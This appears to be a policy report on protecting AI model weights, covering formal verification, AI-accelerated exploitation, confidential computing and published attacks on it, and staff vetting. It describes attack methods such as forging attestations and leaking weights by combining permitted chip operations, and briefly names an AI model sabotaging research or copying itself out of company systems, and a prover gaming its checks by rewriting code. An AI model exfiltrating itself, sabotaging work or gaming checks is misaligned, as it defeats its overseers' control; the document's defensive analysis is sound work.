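Exploiting software flaws was the most common way in for intruders in Mandiant's cases for the sixth year in a row, accounting for 32 percent of intrusions. Most companies look for flaws by testing, but a test covers only the inputs that someone tries. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. The best-known example is seL4, the core of a small operating system, which took about 2 person-years to write and 20 to verify. Few companies could put that much labor into verification.

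In October 2026, Anthropic and the startup Theorem published proofs for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. If all 15 people Anthropic lists had worked on it full time for a month, the total would be 1.25 person-years, not counting any earlier work on the tools.

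The project saved labor by reusing tests that already existed. Many open-source libraries have a fuzz harness, a short program that feeds random data to the library to see whether it crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the method turns a harness into a theorem:

- A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design, with added checks that turn most memory errors into crashes.
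- Software generates a precise statement that this program never crashes, using mathematical models of the processor and of Linux.
- Claude writes a proof of the statement, typically about 600,000 lines long.
- Rocq, a proof checker, confirms every step, so nobody has to trust Claude or read the proof.

If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the statement for the repaired version. The scoring penalizes such changes, because otherwise Claude could rewrite the program so that it trivially can't crash. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach.

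The proofs establish that 239 test programs finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no memory errors or failed internal checks. Some of these programs also check results, such as whether a file is unchanged after compression and decompression, and the proofs cover those checks too. The guarantee applies to programs that do one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, and it depends on the models of the processor and Linux being accurate.

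The seL4 team proved much more than this, namely that the kernel does what its specification requires. Lim and colleagues also object that a harness usually calls the library in only one way. In their example, a library reads data in pieces, and the harness opens a 64-byte input, reads once and closes it. The proof succeeds and is correct for that use, but it misses a bug. A normal program that reads 40 bytes and then asks for 40 more would run 16 bytes past the end, which is the kind of mistake attackers exploit.

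They propose harnesses that try every legal sequence of calls, and have released them for 29 libraries as a challenge. Proving properties of these harnesses is harder because the sequences can be any length. The 239 proofs remain valid despite the objection, but "verified" describes a test program, not everything a customer might do with the library.

The restriction to RISC-V matters for AI developers because most servers use other processors, commonly x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what two security firms believe is the first published proof covering a complete x86 Linux program. In some projects, people still do much of the work. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026), AI agents built the proofs for parts of a widely used compression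 library, but people wrote and reviewed the statements to prove. The proof for one 338-line function took 183,268 lines.

That library is part of xz-utils, in which a trusted contributor planted a back door that was discovered in 2024. A proof of memory safety would not have ruled out the back door, because malicious code can be memory-safe.

A developer would gain most by verifying the small programs that guard the weights, such as the approval service and the functions that researchers call. But it has to choose the right property to prove. For example, proving that RAND's single-weight function never crashes would not stop a thief from using it to copy the model.

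### The same tools in attackers' hands

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, on June 22, 2026. It says AI will improve defense over time but also increases the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. The agencies expect the most capable models to transform both attack and defense soon: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Their advice to companies was conventional. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they recommended exposing fewer systems, patching faster, isolating or removing old software, managing identities better and rehearsing the response to a breach.

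Two months later, a single operator used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program used by schools and offices. According to Ezra and Zhang, who draw on an investigation by the security company GreyNoise, the agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had been public for four days. Starting from an empty workspace, they made their first break-in in under four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds, and they eventually broke into a total of 395 in 48 countries. The operator used a cheap model that anyone can download, so restricting access to the best models would not have prevented the attack.

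Attackers may not need a published description of a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose agents found an exploit before the patch was public, when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. Attackers can learn more from a patch because it shows which lines of code were wrong. In November, Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reported that Google had discovered an AI framework designed to turn patches into exploits.

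Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also found that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws, and which kinds they find. The flaws that AI discovers are more likely to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine (Kovacs, *Google*, SecurityWeek, 2026). But AI is not the only reason attackers exploit flaws quickly. Mandiant estimated that in 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a patch existed, yet it did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches and still blamed most intrusions on basic human and organizational failures.

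### Which side gains first

AI has made software flaws much easier to find than to fix. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the figures for May.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
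| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known fix doubled from 6 to 12 percent. But Anthropic reported about 21 flaws per day over this period while maintainers fixed about 3, so the number of reported flaws without a known fix tripled to nearly 4,500. The comparison is rough because the November count covers more of Anthropic's models and Anthropic sent some of the newer reports without an outside check. Most of the findings are probably real, since outside security firms confirmed 94 percent of those they reviewed.

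Anthropic says it can report flaws only as fast as people can check them. Maintainers then have to write and release a fix, and their users have to install it. An attacker can skip all of these steps and can benefit from an exploit even if it crashes half of its targets, whereas a company can't accept a patch that crashes half of its servers.

Suppose attackers have a working exploit four hours after a supplier releases a patch, and a developer takes three days to test and install the patch. The developer is exposed for 68 hours. Attackers working twice as fast would add only two hours to that, while a developer that patched within six hours would be exposed for only two. Automated testing and gradual installation, starting with a few servers, can bring most of that improvement within months. Firmware updates are harder to speed up because they often require taking servers out of service,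 sometimes in the middle of a training run.

Fast patching doesn't help when the attack comes before the patch, as it did with PHP. In those cases, a developer has to rely on running less software near the weights and on monitoring what an intruder does after getting in.

Attackers will therefore probably benefit before defenders do wherever a developer depends on other people's patches. Rosen and Covino expect defenders to adapt more slowly than attackers unless governments give them sustained support. They argue that giving defenders early access to a powerful model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, helps only if they patch in time.

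A developer has an advantage over attackers in finding flaws in its own private code. It can search the code with its strongest unreleased model and install repairs without publishing a patch for attackers to study. An outsider has to steal the code before searching it. The interfaces, approval software and network filters that guard the weights are often private code, so a developer can start repairing them immediately.

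## Confidential computing and hardware roots of trust

Even if a developer patches its software quickly, an intruder may sometimes take over a server that runs its models. Encryption protects the weights on the disk and on the network, and NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management* (2026), a list of requirements for companies that rent out its AI chips, calls for encryption in both places. But the server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder who controls its operating system can then normally copy them from memory.

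Confidential computing uses hardware to keep the decrypted weights in a part of the machine that the operating system and its administrators can't read. On servers, this part is usually a confidential virtual machine, a separate computer simulated inside the real one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that no other software on the machine has.

### How a server gets the key

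The developer needs evidence that a machine has this protection before giving it the weights. A hardware root of trust and attestation provide that evidence. The root of trust is a component, fixed at manufacture, that holds secret keys and checks that the device starts with genuine firmware. Attestation is a signed proof from the device of its identity and the software it is running.

In the arrangement that Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe, an Intel processor runs the confidential virtual machine and NVIDIA chips do the model's calculations. Starting a new server then involves roughly these steps:

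1. During manufacture, the maker fixes a secret key in each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, each chip checks that its firmware carries the maker's signature. The processor also computes a fingerprint of the software in the virtual machine, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single bit.
3. A key server, which the developer runs elsewhere, sends the new machine a random number. The machine returns signed reports that include the fingerprints and the random number, so an attacker can't reuse an old report.
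4. The key server checks the signatures against the makers' certificates and the fingerprints against an approved list. If they match, it sends the decryption key for the weights in a form that only that virtual machine can open.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips over an encrypted connection.
6. Requests arrive encrypted, and the model's answers leave encrypted.

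A thief who copies the disk gets the encrypted weights but not the key. An administrator can shut the machine down but can't read the weights. If someone adds code that sends the weights elsewhere, the software's fingerprint changes and the key server doesn't release the key.

Attestation shows which software started, but not whether that software is safe. The program that serves the model runs inside the protected machine and can read the weights. If it has a flaw, an attacker may be able to take it over by sending it a malicious request, and the hardware won't prevent this. The approved software therefore has to be small and well tested, like the signed code in a weight enclave.

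The key server also becomes a target, because anyone who can add a fingerprint to its approved list can obtain the key. Changes to the list are rare, so requiring several people to approve each one adds little work.

### From one chip to a whole rack

NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 brought confidential computing to AI chips in 2023. At first it suited models that fit on one chip, but the most capable models are too large. The 865-gigabyte DeepSeek V4-Pro would need at least eleven H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or four of the newer B300s with 288 gigabytes each. Chips working together constantly exchange intermediate results, which also need protection.

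*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that on Hopper, an operator could protect a group of AI chips only by giving one customer every chip in the server and treating the links between them as private. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts the links. An operator can divide a Blackwell server into protected groups of one, two, four or eight chips and share it among several customers.

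Yin and Wang tested pairs of B300s in this mode and measured 510 gigabytes per second between the two chips. To their knowledge, these were the first public measurements of it. A bug in the host's management software stopped them from running calculations on all eight chips. Asad and Grunseid ran models across eight B200s, another Blackwell chip.

| Date | Event | What the protection covers |
|---|---|---|
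| 2023 | NVIDIA ships the H100 | One chip, or later a whole server with a single customer |
| Mid-2024 | RAND describes confidential computing as not ready for production use | |
| May 2025 | Google announces confidential H100 machines for rent | Training and running models |
| May–June 2026 | Two teams publish measurements of Blackwell servers | Up to eight chips with encrypted links |
| July–November 2026 | Vera Rubin racks reach cloud providers and their customers | All 72 AI chips in a rack, by NVIDIA's description |

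NVIDIA announced rack-scale confidential computing for Vera Rubin in January 2026 (CRN Asia, *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, 2026). Each rack combines 72 AI chips with 36 NVIDIA Vera processors, and NVIDIA says the protection covers the whole rack. By July, racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle (Mitchell, *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*, 2026). CoreWeave was offering them to customers by October 1 (Patrizio, *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*, 2026), and Google planned general availability in Europe for November (ServerNews, *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin*, 2026).

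Before renting these racks, a developer still has to ask whether the provider has enabled the confidential mode, since a cloud service may not offer every feature the chip supports.

### What it costs in speed

Confidential mode barely slows calculations. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8 percent of its normal speed. Most of the slowdown comes from moving data between the processor and the AI chips, because every transfer has to pass through encryption and a staging area. Even a tiny transfer takes about a third of a millisecond to set up. Ordinary software for running models makes many tiny transfers and is designed to overlap them, which this mode prevents.

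The slowdown from confidential mode depends heavily on the software. In Yin and Wang's tests of models under heavy load, confidential mode cut output by 13 to 27 percent. Turning off one scheduling option recovered 57 percent of the loss for one model. With that option off, confidential mode itself reduced output by only about 1 percent. Asad and Grunseid found losses of 30 to 40 percent with standard software, and 1 to 3 percent once they configured it well.

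Training slows down more because the chips exchange more data with each other. Asad and Grunseid measured a 10 to 13 percent loss of speed on eight chips. On a $200 million training run, that would add roughly $22 million to $30 million if cost rises in proportion to time. The figure could be higher, since large runs use thousands of chips in many servers and neither team measured the connections between servers. Asad and Grunseid expect these connections to be harder to run efficiently in confidential mode.

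Both teams work for companies in the confidential computing business, and Yin and Wang's main figures come from single runs. But the two teams agree on what takes the extra time, and both publish their unfavorable results. The slowdown may also return with each chip generation. With the same software, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10 percent on a slower Blackwell chip and 26 percent on the B300, because the faster chip spends a larger share of its time waiting for data.

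Confidential mode also disables NVIDIA's detailed performance tracing, which could otherwise leak protected memory. Teams that rely on tracing have to do it on machines without sensitive weights.

### Who uses it

There is little public evidence that leading AI companies protect their own weights with confidential computing. Meta uses it in Private Processing, which lets AI features work on WhatsApp messages without Meta reading them. Protecting a company's weights from intruders requires the same hardware but different rules about who holds the keys.

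NVIDIA's requirements for AI clouds make a hardware root of trust and secure boot mandatory on all platforms but don't list confidential computing. This suggests that only the basic parts of the full protection have become standard.

Standards still lag behind the technology. In May 2026, the US standards agency NIST released a draft on confidential computing in the cloud, *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026), and its European counterpart ETSI published a specification for roots of trust, *Hardware-Based Root of Trust Specification* (2026). Buyers can now cite such documents in contracts instead of writing every requirement themselves.

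As of December 2026, a developer can buy or rent Blackwell servers, turn on confidential mode and serve a model with hundreds of billions of parameters with a performance loss of a few percent. Vera Rubin may extend this to larger models, but it is too new for much outside testing. Nobody has published comparable evidence for a training run across thousands of chips.

### Where current chips fall short of SL5

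The SL5 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, asks for more than confidential mode now provides. It calls for an AI chip that protects the weights even if an attacker controls the host (the processor and software that manage the chip), taps the cables or physically attacks the chip. The chip would keep its own keys where the host can't reach them, accept only firmware signed by its maker, encrypt everything it sends to other chips, and check their identities without relying on the host. The draft names three gaps.

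On NVIDIA's Blackwell AI chips, memory isolation and code checks both depend on the secure mode of the host processor, which usually comes from Intel or AMD. A flaw in that processor can therefore expose weights even if the NVIDIA chip has no flaw. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to control access to its own memory, with rules that the host can't override.

The links between chips have a related weakness. Yin and Wang found that a B300 customer can check the AI chips and the virtual machine, but not the host software that sets up the links or the tables that determine where data on those links can go.

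**Manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks.** This matters because the weights sit unencrypted in the memory of both Hopper and Blackwell chips, as *CloakLM* (2026) explains. Encrypting that memory would slow down every calculation too much, so the chips use access controls to limit which programs can read it. Asad and Grunseid describe data in the chip's memory as encrypted, but Yin and Wang agree with *CloakLM* that only access controls protect it.

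The draft calls for tamper protection around the memory and the computing cores, such as sensors that detect someone opening the chip and circuits that erase its secrets. An attacker who modifies a chip in the factory could bypass all the other protections, so the draft extends tamper protection to design and manufacture.

**Combinations of permitted operations.** As in a weight enclave, an attacker could run signed programs in an order that leaks the weights. Suppose a small part of a model holds four weights in a matrix, with 3 and 5 in the top row and 2 and 7 in the bottom row. Running the model multiplies such matrices by lists of inputs. An attacker who supplies the input (1, 0) gets back (3, 2), the left column of the weights, and supplying (0, 1) returns (5, 7), the right column.

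A compromised host that could choose the inputs and copy out intermediate results could read a matrix with 10,000 columns in 10,000 multiplications. Multiplying a matrix and copying a result are both ordinary operations, and current chips have no mechanism to stop a host from combining them this way.

Outsiders also find it hard to look for other gaps in NVIDIA's confidential mode because the system is proprietary and very complex. For *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) had to reconstruct how it works. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

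### Attacks on the host processors

Since 2025, researchers have shown that the dependence on host processors is a practical weakness. Several attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. The attacker typically needs control of the host's software and a chance to install the board.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built an interposer for current server memory for under $1,000, using secondhand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. An earlier estimate put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. Intel's and AMD's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. By watching for repeats, the researchers worked out the secret key that an Intel processor in a fully updated machine uses to authenticate its attestation reports.

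With that key, they could sign false reports for machines with no protection at all. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own and passed the check while running AI software unprotected. A thief who fooled a developer's key server this way could receive the decryption key on an ordinary computer and read the weights there. The thief would need a copy of the encrypted weights but not physical access to the machines that hold them.

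In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues used an interposer to block selected updates to memory. The processor checks that data in memory has valid encryption, but not that it is the latest version, so it keeps using the old data. The researchers used this to read a protected machine's memory and to make their own virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), earlier attacks that altered memory traffic worked only on an older type of memory.

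Some attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes one that uses only software on the host of an AMD server. The attack redirects some of the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls, so important protections never start even though the startup checks pass. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how software can extract a root secret from AMD's older Milan processors, so a key server that still accepts Milan chips can't rely on their attestations.

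| Attack | Made public | Access needed | Equipment | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Physical | Under $1,000 | A signing key for Intel attestations, in under 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Physical | About $50 | Secrets in protected memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical, plus control of the host | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys inside an AMD confidential machine |
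| Milan key extraction | May 2026 | Software only | None | The root secret behind the chip's attestation keys |
| Mior | September 2026 | Control of the host | None | Protected memory and forged attestations on AMD |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Minutes of physical access, plus control of the host | $159 | Protected memory and forged attestations on Intel |

The WireTap figures come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis of what such attacks mean for networks that anyone can join.

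Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop physical attacks like TEE.fail, and neither plans a fix, SC Media reported. Intel told the researchers that an update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory. An earlier Intel design for personal computers used encryption that varied with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel dropped this variation to protect up to 1 terabyte on servers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also states that a repair requires new processor hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues also told Intel and AMD about DDRop before publishing.

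These attacks are less of a risk for a developer with its own guarded data center than for one that rents machines from strangers, because an outsider has to reach the memory slots. But a dishonest technician could install a DDRop board in minutes, and a supplier could deliver a server with one already installed.

A developer can block many forged attestations by having its key server accept only processors on a list of those it owns. Chuang and colleagues suggest such a list, and a developer could compile one in weeks. The list would also help with a flaw in how machines connect after attestation. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none stopped an attacker from passing along a genuine machine's proof and redirecting the connection to a compromised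 machine. Meta's Private Processing was among the affected systems. The list doesn't help, however, if the attacker has tampered with a machine on it.

The published attacks cover Intel and AMD processors, so they don't show whether NVIDIA's Vera has the same weaknesses.

### Ascend-CC and fused programs

Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design by Dhar and colleagues for Ascend AI chips, does not require the developer to trust the host processor. Thiergart and colleagues cite it as a promising way to close two of the three gaps.

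In such a system, the host handles only encrypted data. It places the encrypted weights in the AI chip's memory, and the chip then blocks the host's access before decrypting them. After the calculation, the chip encrypts the results before restoring the host's access. If the host had access even briefly while the weights were decrypted, it could copy them. An attacker who had compromised the Intel or AMD processor would still see only encrypted data.

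Ascend-CC also has the chip's firmware compare the sequence of tasks with an approved one, so a compromised host can't insert an extra multiplication or copy an intermediate result. This would block the attack on the small matrix above, as long as the approved sequence itself doesn't leak.

A US developer is unlikely to buy Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could use the design as a list of features to request from its own suppliers. Removing the host processor doesn't prevent someone from opening the AI chip and probing its memory, so the chip would still need tamper protection.

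The other way to prevent harmful combinations is to fuse many small operations into one large program that reviewers can check, which needs no new chip. The host starts the program and receives only the final output, so it has no intermediate results to copy.

Fusing is practical for serving a finished model because serving repeats the same calculation for every token. Interpretability researchers change their calculations from day to day and often want the intermediate results that fusing hides. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either method can work for training, fine-tuning and interpretability research.

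### Why the missing features take years

Firmware can change how a chip uses its circuits, but it can't add a private key store, a memory barrier or a tamper sensor that the designers left out. Thiergart and colleagues therefore tell developers to approach chipmakers during architecture planning, well before tapeout (when the design goes to the factory).

Manufacture and delivery add more time. NVIDIA said in January 2026 that Rubin was in full production, and Google planned general availability in Europe for November, ten months later. Suppose a chipmaker agreed in December 2026 to add the missing features, needed two years to design the chip (an invented figure), and then took the same ten months from full production to general availability. Customers would get the chip in October 2029, near the end of the task force's 2028–2029 target. This estimate omits the time between tapeout and full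 production, and any fixes to the first version of the design. The task force lists whether suitable chips will be available in time as an open question.

A chipmaker that already has some of these features in an upcoming design could deliver them sooner. It can also close some gaps with software. For example, Yin and Wang suggest moving the program that sets up the links between chips into its own protected machine, where customers could check it by attestation.

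### Why RAND called it an urgent priority

RAND's 2024 list of urgent priorities includes confidential computing, and most of the list is feasible within about a year. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the schedule here, because RAND's list and the SL5 draft mostly cover different work. Turning on the protection in chips a developer already owns mainly involves software, keys and testing, while obtaining chips that resist physical attack and don't depend on the host requires new hardware. The existing features have also matured since 2024, and Blackwell's encrypted links have removed a large obstacle for models that need several chips.

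The published sources don't give lead times for each job, so the figures below are rough estimates based on the work involved.

| Job | Estimated lead time | What it mainly stops |
|---|---|---|
| Accept attestations only from listed processors | Weeks, once a key server exists | False proofs from machines elsewhere |
| Serve models in confidential mode on existing Blackwell servers | 3 to 9 months | An intruder or administrator who controls the host's software |
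| Train large models in confidential mode | 6 to 18 months, with little public evidence | The same attackers, during training |
| Fuse and verify the programs that serve a model | 6 to 18 months | Harmful combinations of permitted operations |
| Obtain chips with their own memory isolation and tamper protection | 3 years or more | Attacks through the host processor, and many physical attacks |

A developer with Blackwell servers can quickly start serving models in confidential mode, though one with older chips may have to wait for a delivery. Confidential mode protects well against an intruder who has taken over the operating system but can't break the processor's secure mode. Until the new chips arrive, it gives much less assurance against a state that can bribe a technician or tamper with a shipment of servers.

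## Vetting staff and obtaining security clearances

Hardware can hide the weights from a server's administrator, but people still install the servers, approve requests and write the code that handles the weights. An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks the weights, willingly or under coercion. A foreign agency can use bribery, extortion or planted job candidates. Nevo adds that it can also put pressure on the whole organization or use access that the organization itself approved. Checks before hiring work best against planted candidates, but they can't predict that someone will blackmail an honest engineer two years later.

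### Screening, continuous evaluation and clearances

Most large companies use a commercial firm to screen applicants. The firm confirms the applicant's identity, degrees and past jobs, and searches court records for convictions. Under US law, the employer needs the applicant's written permission first, and has to show the applicant the report before rejecting them because of it. The employer can't search intelligence agencies' files, and usually can't require a polygraph test.

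Even confirming identity is harder for a company than for the government. Private employers have no identity-checking framework comparable to the federal one, according to INSA's *Safeguarding National Security by Strengthening Identity Verification Procedures* (2026), a brief from an association of intelligence professionals and contractors. North Korean IT workers have used false identities to get remote jobs. A developer can make this kind of fraud much harder within weeks by meeting new employees in person and checking their documents before giving them a laptop.

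Continuous evaluation looks for changes after hiring. In the US government's version, called continuous vetting, agencies run automated record checks on people they have already approved and investigate when something turns up. This has replaced reinvestigating people every few years, a service the government's main vetting agency stopped offering, with few exceptions, in June 2026. A company can run a simpler version by combining periodic searches of court records with its own login and door badge records and reports from managers.

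A security clearance is a government decision that a person may see classified information. The applicant fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators compare the answers with government, police and credit records and interview people who know the applicant. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, intelligence agencies may add a polygraph test and a psychological evaluation, and the average wait is 9 to 12 months.

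The times for the first two rows below are rough estimates.

| | What it covers | Who sees the records | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company screening | Identity, education, past jobs, convictions | The employer and its screening firm | Days to a few weeks |
| Continuous evaluation by a company | New convictions, use of company systems, conduct at work | The employer, within limits set by privacy law | 2 to 6 months to set up, then ongoing |
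| Government clearance | SF-86 answers, government and police records, interviews | Government investigators; the employer learns the decision but not the findings | 6 to 12 months |

### How long a clearance takes

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most US background investigations. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances, reported the agency's average times for defense contractors' staff from April to June 2026.

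| Clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

Figures for the whole government look better. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives January-to-March averages of 85 days for the group of positions that includes Secret clearances and 148 days, down from 220 six months earlier, for the group that includes Top Secret. But these averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. They also include a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out, so the contractor figures are a better guide for an AI company. All these numbers are approximate, since *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025),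 by Congress's audit office, GAO, reports significant reliability problems in the government's clearance data.

About 80 percent of government workers start after a preliminary decision, before their vetting is complete, according to incomplete data in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). For high-risk positions, the preliminary decision took an average of 24 days from April to June. A developer could similarly give new employees work that doesn't require access to the weights while it finishes vetting them.

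AI may shorten the wait. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official who described using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. The averages for that quarter show no such drop, and a faster investigation would still leave the applicant waiting four months for a decision. The agency's workload also grew, as continuous vetting alerts that needed an investigation tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 during the quarter. Contractors complain that they have no reliable timeline for resolving the alerts.

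### Sponsorship and citizenship

A Top Secret clearance takes eight months, which is still quick for a security measure, but most of an AI company's staff can't apply for one, and that is a larger obstacle than the wait. According to RAND, applicants must need classified information for their official duties and be sponsored by a US government agency. Commercial model weights are not classified, so handling them doesn't create that need. A developer with a classified government contract can get clearances for the people who work on that contract, but not for others with access to the weights.

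Executive Order 12968, from 1995, restricts clearances to US citizens. An agency can make an exception for a foreigner with special expertise, but only if it can investigate the last ten years of the person's life. It can then share only information that the United States would release to the person's country, which rules out almost everything for a Chinese citizen.

Hiring people who already have a clearance shortens the wait. Within the Department of War, transferring an existing clearance to a new job takes about two days, so a former intelligence officer could start quickly on a developer's classified contract. But for a job guarding commercial weights, the old clearance shows only that the government once found the person trustworthy.

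Nevo proposes that DCSA and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, design a screening process for AI staff with sensitive access. He says this may require exceptions to employment law and cites US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules as a precedent. Those rules require private power companies to send workers' fingerprints to the FBI before allowing them unescorted access to a nuclear plant, and non-citizens can qualify for that access. A similar system for AI would let developers check records they can't see now, and it wouldn't exclude non-citizens. It would probably need new legislation, so a developer shouldn't count on having it within a year.

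### The SL5 draft's private substitute

Because most AI staff cannot get government clearances, Thiergart and colleagues propose a private version. A developer would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), from ordinary company access at SenL-1 to custody of the weights at SenL-5. Employees at every level would fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government form. The developer would check their answers against sources that private employers may lawfully use.

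| Level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Basic checks, periodic searches for convictions, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | More extensive checks | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and references | Acceptance of two-person approval, notice of travel |
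| SenL-5 | The same interviews, intensive monitoring | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the company |

The company would repeat the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. It would also rescreen anyone who moves to a more sensitive job or whose behavior raises concern.

The interviews are a modest amount of work if few people need them. As an invented example, suppose 50 employees are at the top two levels and each requires five interviews, which take two hours apiece including notes. That comes to 500 hours, or about a month's work for three investigators. A developer could probably have the form, the interviews and a way of judging the results in place for these employees within three to six months.

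The most sensitive areas require more staff because two authorized people must be present at all times. Only SenL-5 staff may enter unescorted, so even a SenL-4 researcher or a supplier's technician needs a SenL-5 escort. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or at least nine people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. Three sites would need about 30 people. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, and these staff alone could fill that quota.

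Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest approximation of a government clearance that is feasible privately, but they doubt that it is enough for SL5. A company can ask whether an applicant has received money from a foreign agency, but it has no good way to detect a lie. Their draft says developers may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. *PS-3 Personnel Screening*, the SL5 Task Force's later version of the requirement, lets developers choose between the private scheme and a formal government partnership, which it describes as giving the strongest assurance.

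Government vetting also fails sometimes. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI both spied for Moscow for years while they held Top Secret clearances. A developer with access to government vetting would still need to monitor its custodians and require two people to approve sensitive actions.

### Limits in California and Illinois

State privacy laws make repeated screening and close monitoring harder. Thiergart and colleagues name three such laws, two in California and one in Illinois, and leave open how much monitoring is feasible in those states. California matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco.

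The California Privacy Rights Act gives employees the right to see the personal data their employer has collected and, with exceptions, to have it corrected or deleted, so a developer has to plan for employees asking to see their monitoring files. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act covers reports that outside investigators prepare on a person's character and way of life. The employer has to tell the employee about the report, get written permission and offer a copy. In general, the employer needs new permission for each report, so a signature on the first day doesn't cover rescreening every 13 months. An employer that already suspects misconduct can investigate without permission.

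In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act requires employers to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans. Employees can sue an employer that doesn't get consent. The law therefore affects door locks at a secure site that use fingerprints or face scans, as well as background checks that use fingerprints.

None of these laws prohibits vetting. A developer can require people in the most sensitive jobs to agree to vetting, and give other work to employees who refuse. The developer needs employment lawyers to write the forms and set rules for keeping records, which probably adds one to three months the first time.

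### Insider threat programs

An insider threat program brings together warning signs that would look minor to any one department. The security team might see an employee downloading files at night, while a manager knows the employee has just lost a promotion and the travel office knows about an unexplained trip. The SL5 draft calls for a team from information security, personnel security, physical security, human resources and legal affairs. The team should be able to suspend someone's access while it investigates.

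Personnel records are useful because some insiders show signs of trouble before they commit a crime. NIST's guidance, which the draft reproduces, cites compelling evidence that conflicts with colleagues and long-running discontent often precede some kinds of insider crime. But most unhappy employees never steal anything, and staff who expect to be punished for complaining will stop reporting security problems. The team should therefore treat discontent as a reason to review someone's access, not as evidence of guilt.

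A basic program needs a responsible executive, a few investigators, written rules and data that the company mostly already has. A developer can probably start one in two or three months. Detecting someone a state has spent years preparing is much harder, because that person may do nothing unusual until the day of the theft.

Background checks also don't apply to AI agents that work inside the company. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems as a separate form of insider threat. Their first draft contains no measures specific to this threat, although many of the defenses against states would also help.

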